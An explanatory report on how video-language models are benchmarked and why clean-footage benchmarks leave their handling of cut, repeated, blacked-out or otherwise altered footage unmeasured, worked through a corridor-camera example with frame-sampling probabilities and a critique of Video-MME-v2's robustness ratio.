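# Testing video-understanding models on manipulated footage: what clean benchmarks leave unmeasured

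## How video models receive footage and what can be done to it

A video-language model takes frames of a video and a written prompt and replies in text. People use such models to search recordings, caption clips, moderate uploads and answer questions about footage. Developers mostly compare them on benchmarks such as MVBench, MMBench-Video and Video-MME, which are sets of clips with questions attached. These benchmarks use clean footage, meaning footage as the benchmark's makers collected it, with no deliberate alteration or added loss of quality. Outside a benchmark, someone may have cut the recording, rain may have covered the lens, or software may have generated the whole scene. A score on clean footage does not by itself show how well a model handles these conditions.

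The same example appears throughout. A fixed camera in an office corridor faces the door of a meeting room and records for 20 seconds. At 0:08 a woman in a red coat comes out, crosses the view and is gone one second later. At 0:14 a man in a grey jacket does the same. The rest of the clip shows an empty corridor. The question is "Who leaves the room first?", and the options are the woman in the red coat, the man in the grey jacket, both together, or nobody. For the clip as recorded, the correct answer is the woman.

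### From footage to text

At 25 frames per second, the camera produces 500 frames, but most models receive only a small part of them. Choosing which frames to pass on is called frame sampling. Google says its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, which leaves 20 of the 500. Eighteen of these show an empty corridor, one shows the woman and one shows the man. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate.

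Other models take a fixed number of frames, however long the video is. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists limits of 32, 20 and 8 frames per clip for three of them. Eight frames spread over 20 seconds could miss the woman. Models in the same test can also receive different selections of frames. In *MEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of narrative video editing, Qwen3-VL received two frames per second and InternVL3.5 received 32 frames in total, while Gemini did its own sampling.

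Each sampled frame goes to a vision encoder, a neural network that turns regions of the picture into lists of numbers representing what is visible there. A projector, also called a connector, converts those lists into visual tokens, which are in the form the language model uses for text. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write this as z = P(E(x)), where x is the sequence of frames, E the encoder, P the projector and z the sequence of visual tokens. The language model produces its reply from z and the tokens of the question.

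Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, has exactly these parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of visual features into a single token. The model receives time as ordinary text, with a stamp such as "3.0 seconds" before the frames it belongs to. These stamps are normally based on the supplied file's timing, so if someone cuts out a second and saves the result, they still run evenly from zero.

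Tokens take memory and computation, so models limit how many they use. Google's default is 66 tokens per frame, or about 100 per second with sound and metadata, so the corridor clip takes up roughly 2,000. Wu and colleagues point out that stronger compression saves memory and computation but can erase brief events and small objects. An event that falls between the sampled frames is lost before compression, and no encoder can recover it.

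Some newer systems relax this limit. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model selects which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate, though the fixed rate remains the default. In this mode, the model could reload the seconds around 0:08 at a higher frame rate.

### Accuracy and the chance level

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that evaluators use to compare models. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model selects one of several answers for each item. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly, so 130 right out of 200 gives 65%.

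NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways to interpret that figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these 200 items. Generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar items, and it is more uncertain because the 200 are only a sample. Neither describes performance on altered footage unless the benchmark, or the population it represents, includes some.

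A model that picks at random also gets some items right. With k options it succeeds on average once in k tries, so the chance level is 25% for four options and 50% for a yes-or-no question. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards full marks on this point only to those that state the random level for every task. The reason is easy to see from a correction that *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, applies to each question:

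adjusted score = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score over a benchmark is about 0 for random guessing and 1 if every answer is right. An accuracy of 65% becomes a score of 0.53 if every question has four options, but 0.30 if every question has two.

Even the corrected score assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options, but it can often rule some out. "Who leaves the room first?" implies that somebody left and that one person left before the other. A model given no video could discard "nobody" and "both together" from the wording alone and be right half the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calls marks gained this way elimination credit and measures them by pooling the options of several questions, so that picking the least implausible of four is no longer enough.

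So a correct answer does not show that the model used the footage. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) start from the point that ordinary footage usually supports the answer a model would expect anyway. Altering the footage is one way to make the two differ.

Another, more practical reason to test on altered footage is that models may encounter it in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as is practical. For a model that reviews security recordings, those conditions include bad weather and people trying to hide what they are doing.

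### Four kinds of difficult input

Degradation is a loss of visual quality without intent to deceive, for example from rain, motion blur or transmission errors. The scene happened as shown, but less of it is clearly visible.

*Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) defines video forgery as any intentional change made for fabrication and groups the methods by where the change falls. Some methods change the sequence by deleting, duplicating, inserting or shuffling frames. Others change the picture within a frame, for instance by pasting a patch of background over an object or enlarging the picture until a person near the edge drops out of it. This report uses "tampering" slightly more broadly, to mean any deliberate alteration of footage, including trimming a clip for length as well as trimming it to hide a theft.

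Wholly generated footage does not start from a recording. It may be made to deceive, or only for an advertisement or a joke. The law does not always separate it from edited material. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), for example, describes transparency duties meant to help people recognise content that AI has either generated or altered. The difference matters for testing because a generated clip, unlike an edited one, usually has no original to compare it with.

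In the last kind, an attacker computes small pixel changes to mislead a model without people noticing anything unusual. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), for example, targets video-language models this way.

Degradation differs from the other changes to footage in that it is unintentional, but frames alone don't show intent. A black second may come from a loose cable or a hand over the lens, and a missing second from a dropped connection or editing software. A model that receives only frames can at best report that something is wrong with them. Determining who caused the problem, and why, usually requires other evidence.

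### One second, six edits

Suppose that someone edits the second from 0:08 to 0:09, the only one in which the woman appears.

| Edit | What the clip now shows | Answer the footage supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the second | A 19-second clip in which only the man comes out | The man |
| Repeating it | The woman comes out twice, then the man | The woman |
| Covering it with black | A black second, then the man five seconds later | None |
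| Replacing it with an empty second from the same camera | An empty corridor until the man comes out | The man |
| Replacing it with a clip from elsewhere | A second of unrelated footage, then the man | None |
| Reordering: swapping it with the man's second | The man at 0:08, the woman at 0:14 | The man |

Repetition is a content-preserving edit here, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. The others are content-changing edits, after which the footage supports a different answer or none. Covering and removing take away the same second, but only covering shows the viewer that something is missing. The appropriate response to the black second is abstention, which means declining to answer because the footage does not settle the question, but the four options don't allow it. The cut leaves no visible gap, because the corridor was empty just before the woman came out and just after she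 had gone. The shortened clip could therefore pass for an unedited recording of a day when only the man was there.

An answer is therefore "correct" if the footage supports it. A model that answers "the man" after the cut has interpreted its input properly but is wrong about what happened in the corridor.

Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on where it falls and on the question. If any of the six edits is applied to the empty second at 0:17, the woman is still the first to leave. Repeating the second that shows the woman doesn't affect the answer to "Who leaves first?" but invalidates the answer to "How many times does someone come out?". An evaluator therefore has to label each pair of edit and question, rather than each type of edit.

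Existing tests include both manipulations that leave the correct description of a video unchanged and manipulations that alter it. In one probe, Sethuraman and colleagues replaced every frame with four copies, each showing about 19% of the picture in narrow strips on black. They arranged the strips so that the whole scene appears within a short run of frames. No information is lost, and people still recognise the action. In another probe, they cut out a meaningful action and presented the video as complete, which changes what a truthful description would contain.

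*MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) drops, covers, replaces, repeats or rotates one second at the midpoint of each clip. The midpoint of the corridor clip is 0:10, after the woman has gone and before the man comes out, so none of the five edits would change the answer.

### Answering correctly and noticing the edit

A tester can show a model an altered clip and ask the original question, to see whether the model still answers it correctly, or ask whether the footage has been altered, a task known as tampering detection. Agarwal and colleagues test only tampering detection. They ask the model to choose yes or no on whether the video shows signs of tampering "such as corruption, blackouts, rotated frames, repeated frames, or swapped frames".

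A model can answer a question about a clip correctly without detecting an edit, or detect the edit and still answer wrongly. If a tester blacks out the second at 0:17 and asks who left first, a model may well answer "the woman", since the frames that show her and the man leaving are untouched, and then answer "no" when asked about tampering. If the tester instead turns the second that shows the woman leaving upside down, a person would see at once that she still leaves first. A model could report the rotation but choose the man because it failed to recognise an upside-down figure. The answer depends on the frames that show the event, while detection depends on traces of the edit, which may be elsewhere in the clip.

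Sometimes manipulation leaves hardly any trace. The sampled frames show an empty corridor both before and after the clean cut at 0:08, so unless a running clock is in the picture, a model could not have seen the tampering. Scoring its failure to report the cut the same as a failure to mention a black screen would confuse the limits of the footage with the limits of the model.

Testing detection also requires unaltered clips. A model that outputs "yes" for every video catches every edit, but it also raises a false alarm on every clean clip. Agarwal and colleagues guard against this by including the original of each altered video. With equal numbers of both, a model that always outputs "yes" is right half the time, no better than chance.

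## What MVBench, MMBench-Video and Video-MME measure

The three benchmarks differ in where the clips come from, who wrote the questions and how answers are scored. *MVBench* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) is meant to test whether models follow change over time in short clips. *MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao et al., 2024) uses longer videos and has models answer in their own words. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai et al., 2024) covers the widest range of lengths, from a few seconds to an hour.

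| | MVBench | MMBench-Video | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of clips | 11 public video datasets | YouTube | YouTube |
| Number of clips | 3,641 | 609 | 900 |
| Length | Mostly 5 to 35 seconds | 30 seconds to 6 minutes | 11 seconds to 1 hour |
| Questions | 4,000 | 1,998 | 2,700 |
| Origin of the questions | Mostly existing labels, converted by software | Volunteers | Researchers |
| Answer format | Choice of 3 to 5 options | Free text | Choice of 4 options |
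| Score | Share correct | 0 to 3, given by GPT-4 | Share correct |
| Chance level | 27.3% | Not defined | 25% |

### MVBench

To build MVBench, Li and colleagues took nine kinds of question from earlier still-image benchmarks and adapted each to cover what happens over time. For example, "Is the man on the stage?" became "What direction is the man moving?" This produced 20 tasks with 200 questions each. Some tasks require a model to count how often a person repeats an action. Others require it to identify which letter someone wrote first or which of two opposite actions took place.

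The 11 datasets already had labels for what happens in each clip. ChatGPT wrote a question where a dataset had none, and most answer options came directly from the labels. This method depends on unaltered footage because each label describes the clip that the dataset's annotators watched. If someone later cuts out the labelled action, the answer key still lists it.

MVBench's clips are unaltered only in the sense that the model receives them as the benchmark supplies them. For clips from one dataset, Li and colleagues moved the start or end point at random to make events harder to locate. Five of the 20 tasks use CLEVRER, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with colliding objects.

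When MVBench appeared, VideoChat, then one of the better video models, answered 35.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V scored 43.5%, and Li and colleagues' own VideoChat2 scored 51.1%, or 60.4% with a different language model. A version of VideoChat2 that received blank videos and lacked part of the final training scored 34.7%, 0.8 points below VideoChat with the footage. On four of the 20 tasks, including naming the direction in which an object moves and counting repeated actions, the full VideoChat2 with the footage scored 2.5 to 4 points lower than the blank-video version.

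The score also depends on how readily a model replies in the expected form. Li and colleagues end each prompt with "Best option: (" so that the model's next output is a letter. Without those words, the scoring could find an option in only 78% of VideoChat's replies, and the model's accuracy on the same footage fell from 35.5% to 22.8%.

### MMBench-Video

For MMBench-Video, volunteers picked the YouTube clips and wrote the questions and reference answers. Fang and colleagues asked them to favour questions that can't be answered from a single frame, then checked the result by giving GPT-4o either one frame or eight from each video. It scored 26.0 out of 100 with one frame and 54.3 with eight. On Video-MME's short and medium videos, it scored 54.0 with one frame and 68.0 with eight, so a single frame was enough to get most of the eight-frame score.

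Part of the gain on MMBench-Video from using eight frames instead of one may come from seeing more scenes rather than from following events in order. The benchmark's videos average 33 shots (stretches of footage between two cuts), so eight frames can show up to eight different shots.

GPT-4 scores each free-text answer from 0 to 3 for how similar its content is to the reference answer. The choice of judge greatly affects the scores. One version of GPT-4 gave the model Video-LLaVA an average of 1.05, while one version of GPT-3.5 gave it 2.09. Two of the researchers also rated replies to 100 questions by hand, and GPT-4's scores were much closer to theirs than GPT-3.5's were. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-4o led with 2.15 when it received one frame per second, while the best open model built for video scored 1.14.

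The judge scores replies against the reference answer, so the scoring can't account for edits to the footage. If someone covers the second in which the woman leaves the meeting room, a model that replies "the footage doesn't show who left first" is right about its input. The reply would still lose marks because the reference answer is still the woman.

The hallucination questions in MMBench-Video, which test whether a model makes up content, do seem to reward caution. Without any frames, GPT-4o averaged 0.25 on the whole benchmark but 1.82 on these questions, presumably because a model that doesn't describe the video won't make up content about it.

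### Video-MME

For Video-MME, researchers watched each video in full and wrote three questions about it. A second person checked that each question was clear and its answer correct. Fu and colleagues then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions without the videos and sent any it could answer back for revision. On the final set, Gemini answered less than 15% of the questions correctly from the text alone.

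That figure is below the chance level of 25% because the filter removed the questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly, including its lucky guesses. The figure therefore applies only to that model, and another might still answer more of the questions from their wording.

In Video-MME, Fu and colleagues score a reply by matching its letter to the answer key, without a judge. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 75.0% from frames alone and 81.3% with subtitles, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.9% and 77.2%. Scores have since moved closer to the maximum. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists developer-reported scores of 87.4% for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and 89.5% for Seed 2.0 Pro in February.

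### The case for clean footage

It makes sense to start with unaltered footage, because a tester can measure the effect of a change only against a result without it. If a model gets the corridor question wrong after someone flips the second of video that shows the woman, the flip can explain the error only if the model answers correctly on the original. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore pair each artificially degraded clip in *GRAPE-Bench* with its clean original and ask the same questions about both.

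Clean footage also keeps the answer key valid, so no one has to recheck the answers. Fu and colleagues estimated that in a sample of Video-MME's short videos, which lasted 82.5 seconds on average, the parts a person needs to see to be convinced of the answer added up to 28.8 seconds. An edit to one second at a random point would therefore affect the evidence for roughly a third of the questions. Applying the six edits from the corridor example to all of Video-MME would create 16,200 edit-question pairs to check.

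Clean footage removes one source of difference between two scores but leaves others, which weakens the argument that it makes scores comparable. Everyone who runs Video-MME uses the same videos and answer key, but in Fu and colleagues' own tests GPT-4V received 10 frames per video and GPT-4o received 384. Subtitles added about six points to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. On MMBench-Video, scores also depend on the version of the judge model.

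### What a clean score leaves open

Two models could each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly on clean clips. If one second were then repeated in every clip, at a point where the repetition doesn't change the answer, one model could still get 74 right and the other only 50. Their clean scores wouldn't show this difference, because no question in the set depended on how a model handles a repeated second.

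Clean benchmarks also do little to reward a model for saying that it can't tell, because the footage supports an answer to every question. MVBench offers "not sure" in its task about opposite actions, but only as a wrong option alongside the real action and its reverse. A model trained on such scores would learn never to choose "not sure", which works on clean footage but fails on the corridor clip with the black second.

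A score on a clean benchmark also doesn't show that a model can tell an edited video from an unedited one. Most YouTube videos are edited before upload, and the 33 shots in an average MMBench-Video clip imply about 32 cuts. A model that treated every cut as a sign of tampering would raise false alarms throughout. These benchmarks reward a model for accepting cuts as normal, which is sensible for YouTube but could be a disadvantage with security footage, where there shouldn't be any cuts.

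Agarwal and colleagues, who built their tampering test from MVBench clips, criticise all three benchmarks for overlooking deliberate manipulation. The benchmarks do overlook it, but they were designed to measure understanding, not resistance to tampering. Readers can mistake a high score for a sign of both, partly because benchmark papers use the word "robust" for several different things. Fu and colleagues, for instance, ask how robust models are to video length, and find that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score falls from 81.7% on short videos to 67.4% on long ones.

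### Video-MME-v2

Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) released *Video-MME-v2*, the successor to Video-MME, in April 2026 and made robustness one of its main aims. On the project page, *Video-MME v2*, they explain that scores on the older benchmark had begun to level off near the top while users still noticed clear weaknesses.

The new set has 800 YouTube videos with four questions each, 3,200 in all. The videos last 10.4 minutes on average, and more than 80% date from 2025 or later, which makes it less likely that models saw them in training. Questions normally have eight options, so random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. At least one wrong option per question fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail. Twelve people wrote the questions and 50 others checked them, which took 3,300 hours in total. They also removed questions that Gemini-3-Pro could answer from the text alone.

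The questions fall into three levels: finding and combining information, following events over time, and complex reasoning. More unusually, the four questions about a video form a group, and the score depends on how many of them a model gets right together.

The four questions in a consistency group test one skill in different ways. A counting group might ask for the number of players in one frame, the kinds of action in a short stretch, the repetitions of one action and the number of segments in the whole video. If a model answers N of the four correctly, the group's score is (N/4)². Four correct answers give 1, three give 0.56, two give 0.25 and one gives 0.06, so a model that gets only one right by luck earns little credit.

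In a coherence group, the questions follow the steps of one argument, and only the correct answers before the first error count. The dataset's description, MME-Benchmarks' *Video-MME-v2*, gives the example of a shell game, in which a performer hides a ball under one of several shells and moves them around. The questions ask whether there was a ball under any shell, where it was at the end, where it was after the first swap and where it started. If a model misses only the third question, the fourth answer doesn't count, so it scores (2/4)², or 0.25. In a consistency group, the same three right answers would score (3/4)², or about 0.56. The dataset's description and the project page apply this squaring to both kinds of group, but the paper mentions it only for consistency groups.

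Gemini-3-Pro had the best group score of the models in the paper, 49.4 out of 100, compared with 90.7 for human experts. The model's score fell from 64.0 on the first level to 50.0 on the second and 40.6 on the third. These figures include sound, and without it the overall score was 38.2. Like the 2024 results, these scores date from the benchmark's launch. By November 2026, He and colleagues were testing newer models such as Qwen3.8 and GPT-6 Luna on their own benchmark.

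Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 score close to 90% on the old Video-MME, but on the new version they answer 60.5% and 54.4% of individual questions correctly and have group scores of 43.3 and 36.1. The larger number of answer options explains only a little of the drop. After correction for guessing, Seed 2.0 Pro still falls from 0.86 on the old benchmark to 0.55 on the new one. Much of the apparent ceiling in 2026 was therefore due to the old questions.

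None of this involves altered footage. He and colleagues, comparing benchmarks, count zero types of perturbation for both Video-MME and Video-MME-v2. In Video-MME-v2, "robustness" means that a model correctly answers a set of related questions about the same video. The corridor clip shows how this differs from resilience to tampering. If someone cuts out the second in which the woman appears, a model may answer that one person came out, that it was a man, that his jacket was grey and that nobody left before him. These answers are consistent with one another, but together they give a wrong account of what happened in the corridor.

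The choice of videos narrows the test further. Fu, Yuan and colleagues used view counts to keep out poor and noisy footage, and half of the videos have more than 355,000 views. Dim recordings from a fixed camera are unlikely to pass this filter. One category comes close to manipulation, because models must spot and explain things that defy ordinary physics, such as magic tricks and visual effects. But the effect is part of the published video and the question directs the model to it, so the model isn't being asked about a change that someone made to hide something.

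### Testing the "robustness ratio"

Fu, Yuan and colleagues also divide each model's group score by its accuracy on single questions and treat the ratio as an indicator of robustness. The ratio is 74.7% for Gemini-3-Pro and 40.4% for the small model LLaVA-Video-7B. They read the lower ratio as a sign that the smaller model is less consistent across related questions.

A simple calculation tests that reading. Suppose a model has no consistency at all beyond its accuracy. It answers each of the four questions correctly with probability p, and success on one question has no bearing on the others. The number of correct answers N then has mean 4p and variance 4p(1 − p). The average of N² is the variance plus the square of the mean:

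4p(1 − p) + 16p² = 4p + 12p²

Dividing by 16 gives the expected score of a consistency group, (p + 3p²)/4. Dividing this by the accuracy p gives the expected ratio:

expected ratio = (1 + 3p)/4

The ratio therefore rises with accuracy even when the answers are independent of one another. A model that guesses at random among eight options would have an expected ratio of 34%, and a perfect model would have 100%. The formula gives the following values for the eight models in the paper's comparison.

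| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reported ratio (%) | Expected ratio (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.1 | 74.7 | 74.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.1 | 69.6 | 70.8 | −1.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 60.5 | 71.6 | 70.4 | +1.2 |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | 56.1 | 68.8 | 67.1 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (512 frames) | 55.9 | 69.9 | 66.9 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (512 frames) | 49.6 | 63.3 | 62.2 | +1.1 |
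| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 40.4 | 43.0 | −2.6 |

Accuracy alone predicts every ratio to within about three points. For the human experts, the predicted ratio is 96.2% and the actual ratio is 95.6%. Gemini-3-Pro's lead over LLaVA-Video-7B in this column almost exactly matches what their accuracies predict. The ratio is therefore not separate evidence of robustness, and reporting it alongside accuracy comes close to counting the same result twice.

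The reported ratios don't establish that the models' answers are independent, because they mix both kinds of group and the formula describes only consistency groups. The separate scores suggest that a little under two thirds of the groups are consistency groups. For these alone, an accuracy of 66.1% gives an expected score of 49.3, which is still close to Gemini-3-Pro's 50.8, provided that its accuracy in these groups is about the same as overall.

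On coherence groups, by contrast, Gemini-3-Pro's reported score of 47.0 is well above what independent answers would give. If M is the number of correct answers before the first error, independent answers with accuracy p give an average M² of p + 3p² + 5p³ + 7p⁴. At 66.1% accuracy, the expected group score is 29.7, or 39.4 if the score uses M/4 without squaring. Part of the reason for the gap is that the questions in these groups get harder from first to last, so errors tend to come late and lower the score less. Some groups may also be easier than others throughout, or a model that understands the first step may be more likely to get the next. The published totals don't separate these explanations. The near-perfect match for Gemini-3-Pro in the table is thus partly luck, since the penalty for early errors and the links between answers happen to offset each other.

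A useful measure of consistency would look at what remains after accuracy has had its effect. Let ρ be the average correlation between getting one question in a group right and getting another right. For consistency groups, the expected ratio then becomes:

(1 + 3p)/4 + 3ρ(1 − p)/4

At Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the ratio by about five points. The model's actual score in consistency groups corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09, again assuming the same accuracy there as overall. A proper calculation would need each model's accuracy within each kind of group. Even then, a positive correlation could mean only that some videos are easier than others.

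### What developers report

Developers report video results in much the same terms as the benchmark papers. According to a note in Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, the company scored multiple-choice questions by matching the answer text. It sampled one frame per second, up to 256 frames for most tests. The other measures in the note cover captions, open-ended answers and finding the moment that matches a description.

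Comparing such figures requires checking their sources. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its Video-MME scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard, which separates results by video length and subtitle use. AI Stats relies on developers' own reports and sometimes fills gaps by copying a score from a related model. For example, it gives Gemini Embedding 2, released in March 2026, the same 84.8% as Gemini 2.5 Pro and labels the score a fallback.

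Two different scores could also be reported as a model's Video-MME-v2 result. Gemini-3-Pro scores 66.1 on plain accuracy but 49.4 on the measure used for the benchmark's own ranking. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, uses plain accuracy as its main measure for Video-MME-v2, so a developer who relies on it would publish a figure comparable to the 66.1.

In a more recent announcement, Doshi and Lučić list "more accurate anomaly detection" among the benefits of letting Gemini choose which parts of a video to load. In video analysis, an anomaly usually means an unusual event in the scene, such as a person in a closed area or a car on the wrong side of the road, rather than a sign of tampering. A model could become much better at finding such events and still accept a recording that is missing a second.

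## How frame sampling decides which edits a model can see

An edit can affect a model's answer only through the frames the model receives. If no sampled frame comes from the edited second, the model can't detect the edit or be misled by it. A tester who doesn't check which frames were sampled could count the same unseen edit as a failure in a detection test, because the model didn't report it, and as a success in a robustness test, because the model's answer didn't change.

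### The chance of sampling an edit

Suppose that a model takes N frames, evenly spaced over a video of T seconds, so that the spacing is T/N. If an edit of d seconds is shorter than the spacing, it contains a frame only if it starts within the d seconds before that frame. There is one such stretch per frame, so the chance for an edit at a random position is d divided by T/N. An edit at least as long as the spacing can't fit between two frames and always contains one. This gives:

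P(sampled) = min(1, dN/T)

For an edit of one second, the formula gives these values:

| Video length | Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance of sampling the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 10.4 minutes | 64 | 9.75 | 0.10 |
| 10.4 minutes | 256 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 10.4 minutes | 512 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Any | One per second | 1 | 1 |

The average video in *Video-MME-v2* lasts 10.4 minutes, and most of the open models tested on it received 64 or 512 frames. Most of Google's video tests used no more than 256. The formula ignores a small effect at the ends of a video. A one-second edit that must fit within a 20-second clip can start only in the first 19 seconds, which raises the chance that a sampled frame shows it from 0.40 to 0.42.

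The last row holds only if the model has no limit on frames. In *Moment-Video*, a test on very brief events, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran most open models at one frame per second with a limit of 64 frames. With that limit, a 10.4-minute video gets about one frame every ten seconds, even though the setting is still called "1 fps".

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* that can be used to roughly check the formula. They inserted pictures for 0.21 to 0.29 seconds at random times and sampled one frame every two seconds. The formula predicts hits in 10.5% to 14.5% of the videos, and the measured rate was 11.2%. For insertions of about 0.1 seconds, it predicts 5%, but the measured rate was 10%. The scoring allowed some tolerance around the inserted frames, which may explain the difference.

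A frame sampled during an event doesn't always show what happened. Liu and colleagues marked 609 brief events that viewers needed to see to answer the questions. The events lasted 0.70 seconds on average, so by the formula, sampling one frame per second would catch at most 70% of them. Reviewers who looked at the sampled frames found adequate evidence for only 42% to 44%. The gap is partly due to the frame limit on long videos and to frames that caught an event without showing it clearly.

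### Edits at a fixed position

The formula assumes a random position. If the position is fixed and the model always samples at the same times, the outcome doesn't depend on chance. *HanDyVQA* (2025), a test on how hands handle objects, uses a common rule that divides the video into equal segments and takes the frame at the centre of each. With eight frames, this rule samples the corridor clip at 1.25 seconds and every 2.5 seconds after that. The frame at 8.75 seconds shows the woman. The man appears between 14 and 15 seconds, so the frames at 13.75 and 16.25 seconds miss him on every run. Spacing eight frames evenly from the first frame to the last would include both people.

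Agarwal and colleagues put their edits at the midpoint because, in pilot tests, edits near the start or end could be mistaken for scene cuts. They made the edits one second long partly because some models' sampling could skip anything shorter. Under the centre-of-segment rule, however, a frame falls exactly on the midpoint only if the number of frames is odd. Otherwise, the midpoint is halfway between two frames.

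Suppose a model recognises every altered frame it receives, and is tested on 100 clips of 20 seconds, each with a one-second edit centred on the midpoint. With eight evenly spaced frames per clip, it would detect none of the edits, and with nine it would detect all of them, although its ability to recognise tampering hasn't changed. If the edits were at random positions, it would detect about 40 with eight frames and 45 with nine.

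In a benchmark with clips of different lengths, the eight-frame model would receive the centred edit only in clips of up to eight seconds. Its average score would depend heavily on how many short clips the benchmark contains. Testers can avoid this by placing the edit at several random positions in each clip and using the same positions for every model.

### Edits that leave every frame authentic

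Covering or rotating a second of footage alters its frames, and replacing it inserts frames that don't belong there. A model that receives one of these frames has some evidence of the edit, although a replacement from the same empty corridor may look just like its neighbours. Removing, repeating or reordering footage leaves every remaining frame exactly as the camera recorded it, so the only evidence is in how the frames relate to one another and to their timestamps.

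Cutting one second from a video adds one second to the real time between the sampled frames on either side of the cut. At one frame per second, that gap doubles from one second to two, which is easier to notice than an increase from 2.5 seconds to 3.5, or from 9.75 to 10.75 when 64 frames cover 10.4 minutes. The edited file's timestamps still run evenly, so a model can detect the longer gap only if something in the picture moves at a known speed.

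Repeating the one second in which the woman appears produces two seconds of footage of her. A model that samples a frame every 2.5 seconds gets at most one frame from them, so it can't detect the repetition. At one frame per second, it gets the same picture of her twice. To notice that two seconds have been swapped, a model needs frames from both and some clue to their correct order, and the corridor clip contains no such clue.

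Cuts also shift the sampling times for the rest of the video. If someone removes two empty seconds near the start of the corridor clip, the woman is still the first to leave. But eight frames spread over the remaining 18 seconds now show the man leaving but not the woman. A model that answers "the man" is wrong about the clip, but its answer fits the frames it received. Without a record of those frames, a tester would probably conclude that the cut had confused the model.

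In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when frames show the order of events. In one example, the early frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and the later ones show the lamp on and the notebook open, so the frames don't show which changed first. For each of 579 recorded episodes, they built versions of the input with equal numbers of frames. In most episodes, one version showed the order and the other didn't. They instructed models to answer "unclear" unless the frames showed the order.

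GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right order in 97.7% of cases where the frames established one and correctly abstained in 96.9% of the others. MiniCPM-V4.7, an open model, gave the right order in 93.9% of the first group but correctly abstained in only 21.6% of the second. Extra frames helped only if they contained the missing evidence. For 15 of the 16 open configurations, adding two frames that did not establish the order changed accuracy by no more than five points. The conditions were favourable because nobody had altered the footage and the prompt warned the models not to guess.

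Models make some use of frame order. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames for 1,000 questions, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7.9 points across three models. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting questions fell from 21.4% to 11.0%. None of the three did worse on questions about whether a brief event had occurred, which often require only one good frame.

### How models choose frames

Models that sample a fixed number of frames, or a fixed number per second, use the same frames whatever the question. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual settings of four small models. Qwen2.5-VL takes two frames per second, up to 768 frames, and SmolVLM takes one per second, up to 50. On MVBench, InternVL3 received 16 frames and Ovis2 at most 12. With these settings, a one-second edit at a random point in a 30-second clip would always appear in the frames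 given to the first two models, but would appear with a probability of 0.53 for InternVL3 and at most 0.40 for Ovis2.

Other systems choose frames based on the question. *Generative Frame Sampler for Long Video Understanding* (2025) describes a basic version that takes one frame per second, scores how well each matches the wording of the question and keeps the best matches. For "Who leaves the room first?", it would probably favour frames showing people and drop a black frame at 0:17. For a question about tampering, it might keep that frame. A model that answers the first question correctly but doesn't report the edit may therefore have received different frames for the two questions.

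Zhao and colleagues measured how much the prompt's wording affects which frames the sampler from that paper selects, using a budget of one frame every two seconds. The sampler selected the inserted picture in 15.3% of videos when the prompt was a general request for a summary, barely more than the 12.9% for evenly spaced frames. The rate was 65.0% when the prompt asked what the inserted picture showed and 29.9% when it asked when the picture appeared.

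Selection methods that ignore the question can also miss events. *Swift Sampling* (2026) chooses frames where the picture changes sharply, but with 16 frames it missed some of the times one person handed another a phone, and the model counted one handover instead of three. *A.I.R* (2025) divides the video into events and reserves at least one frame for each, which helps only if the software recognises the event. When Liu and colleagues tried an adapted version with 64 frames, it covered 559 to 562 of their 609 events, while even spacing covered 582.

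Some systems, such as the Gemini mode that Doshi and Lučić describe, let the model load footage more than once. The formula then applies to each load separately. A black frame on the first pass might lead the model to load that part more densely, but a clean cut between two empty views of the corridor shows nothing that would prompt a second load.

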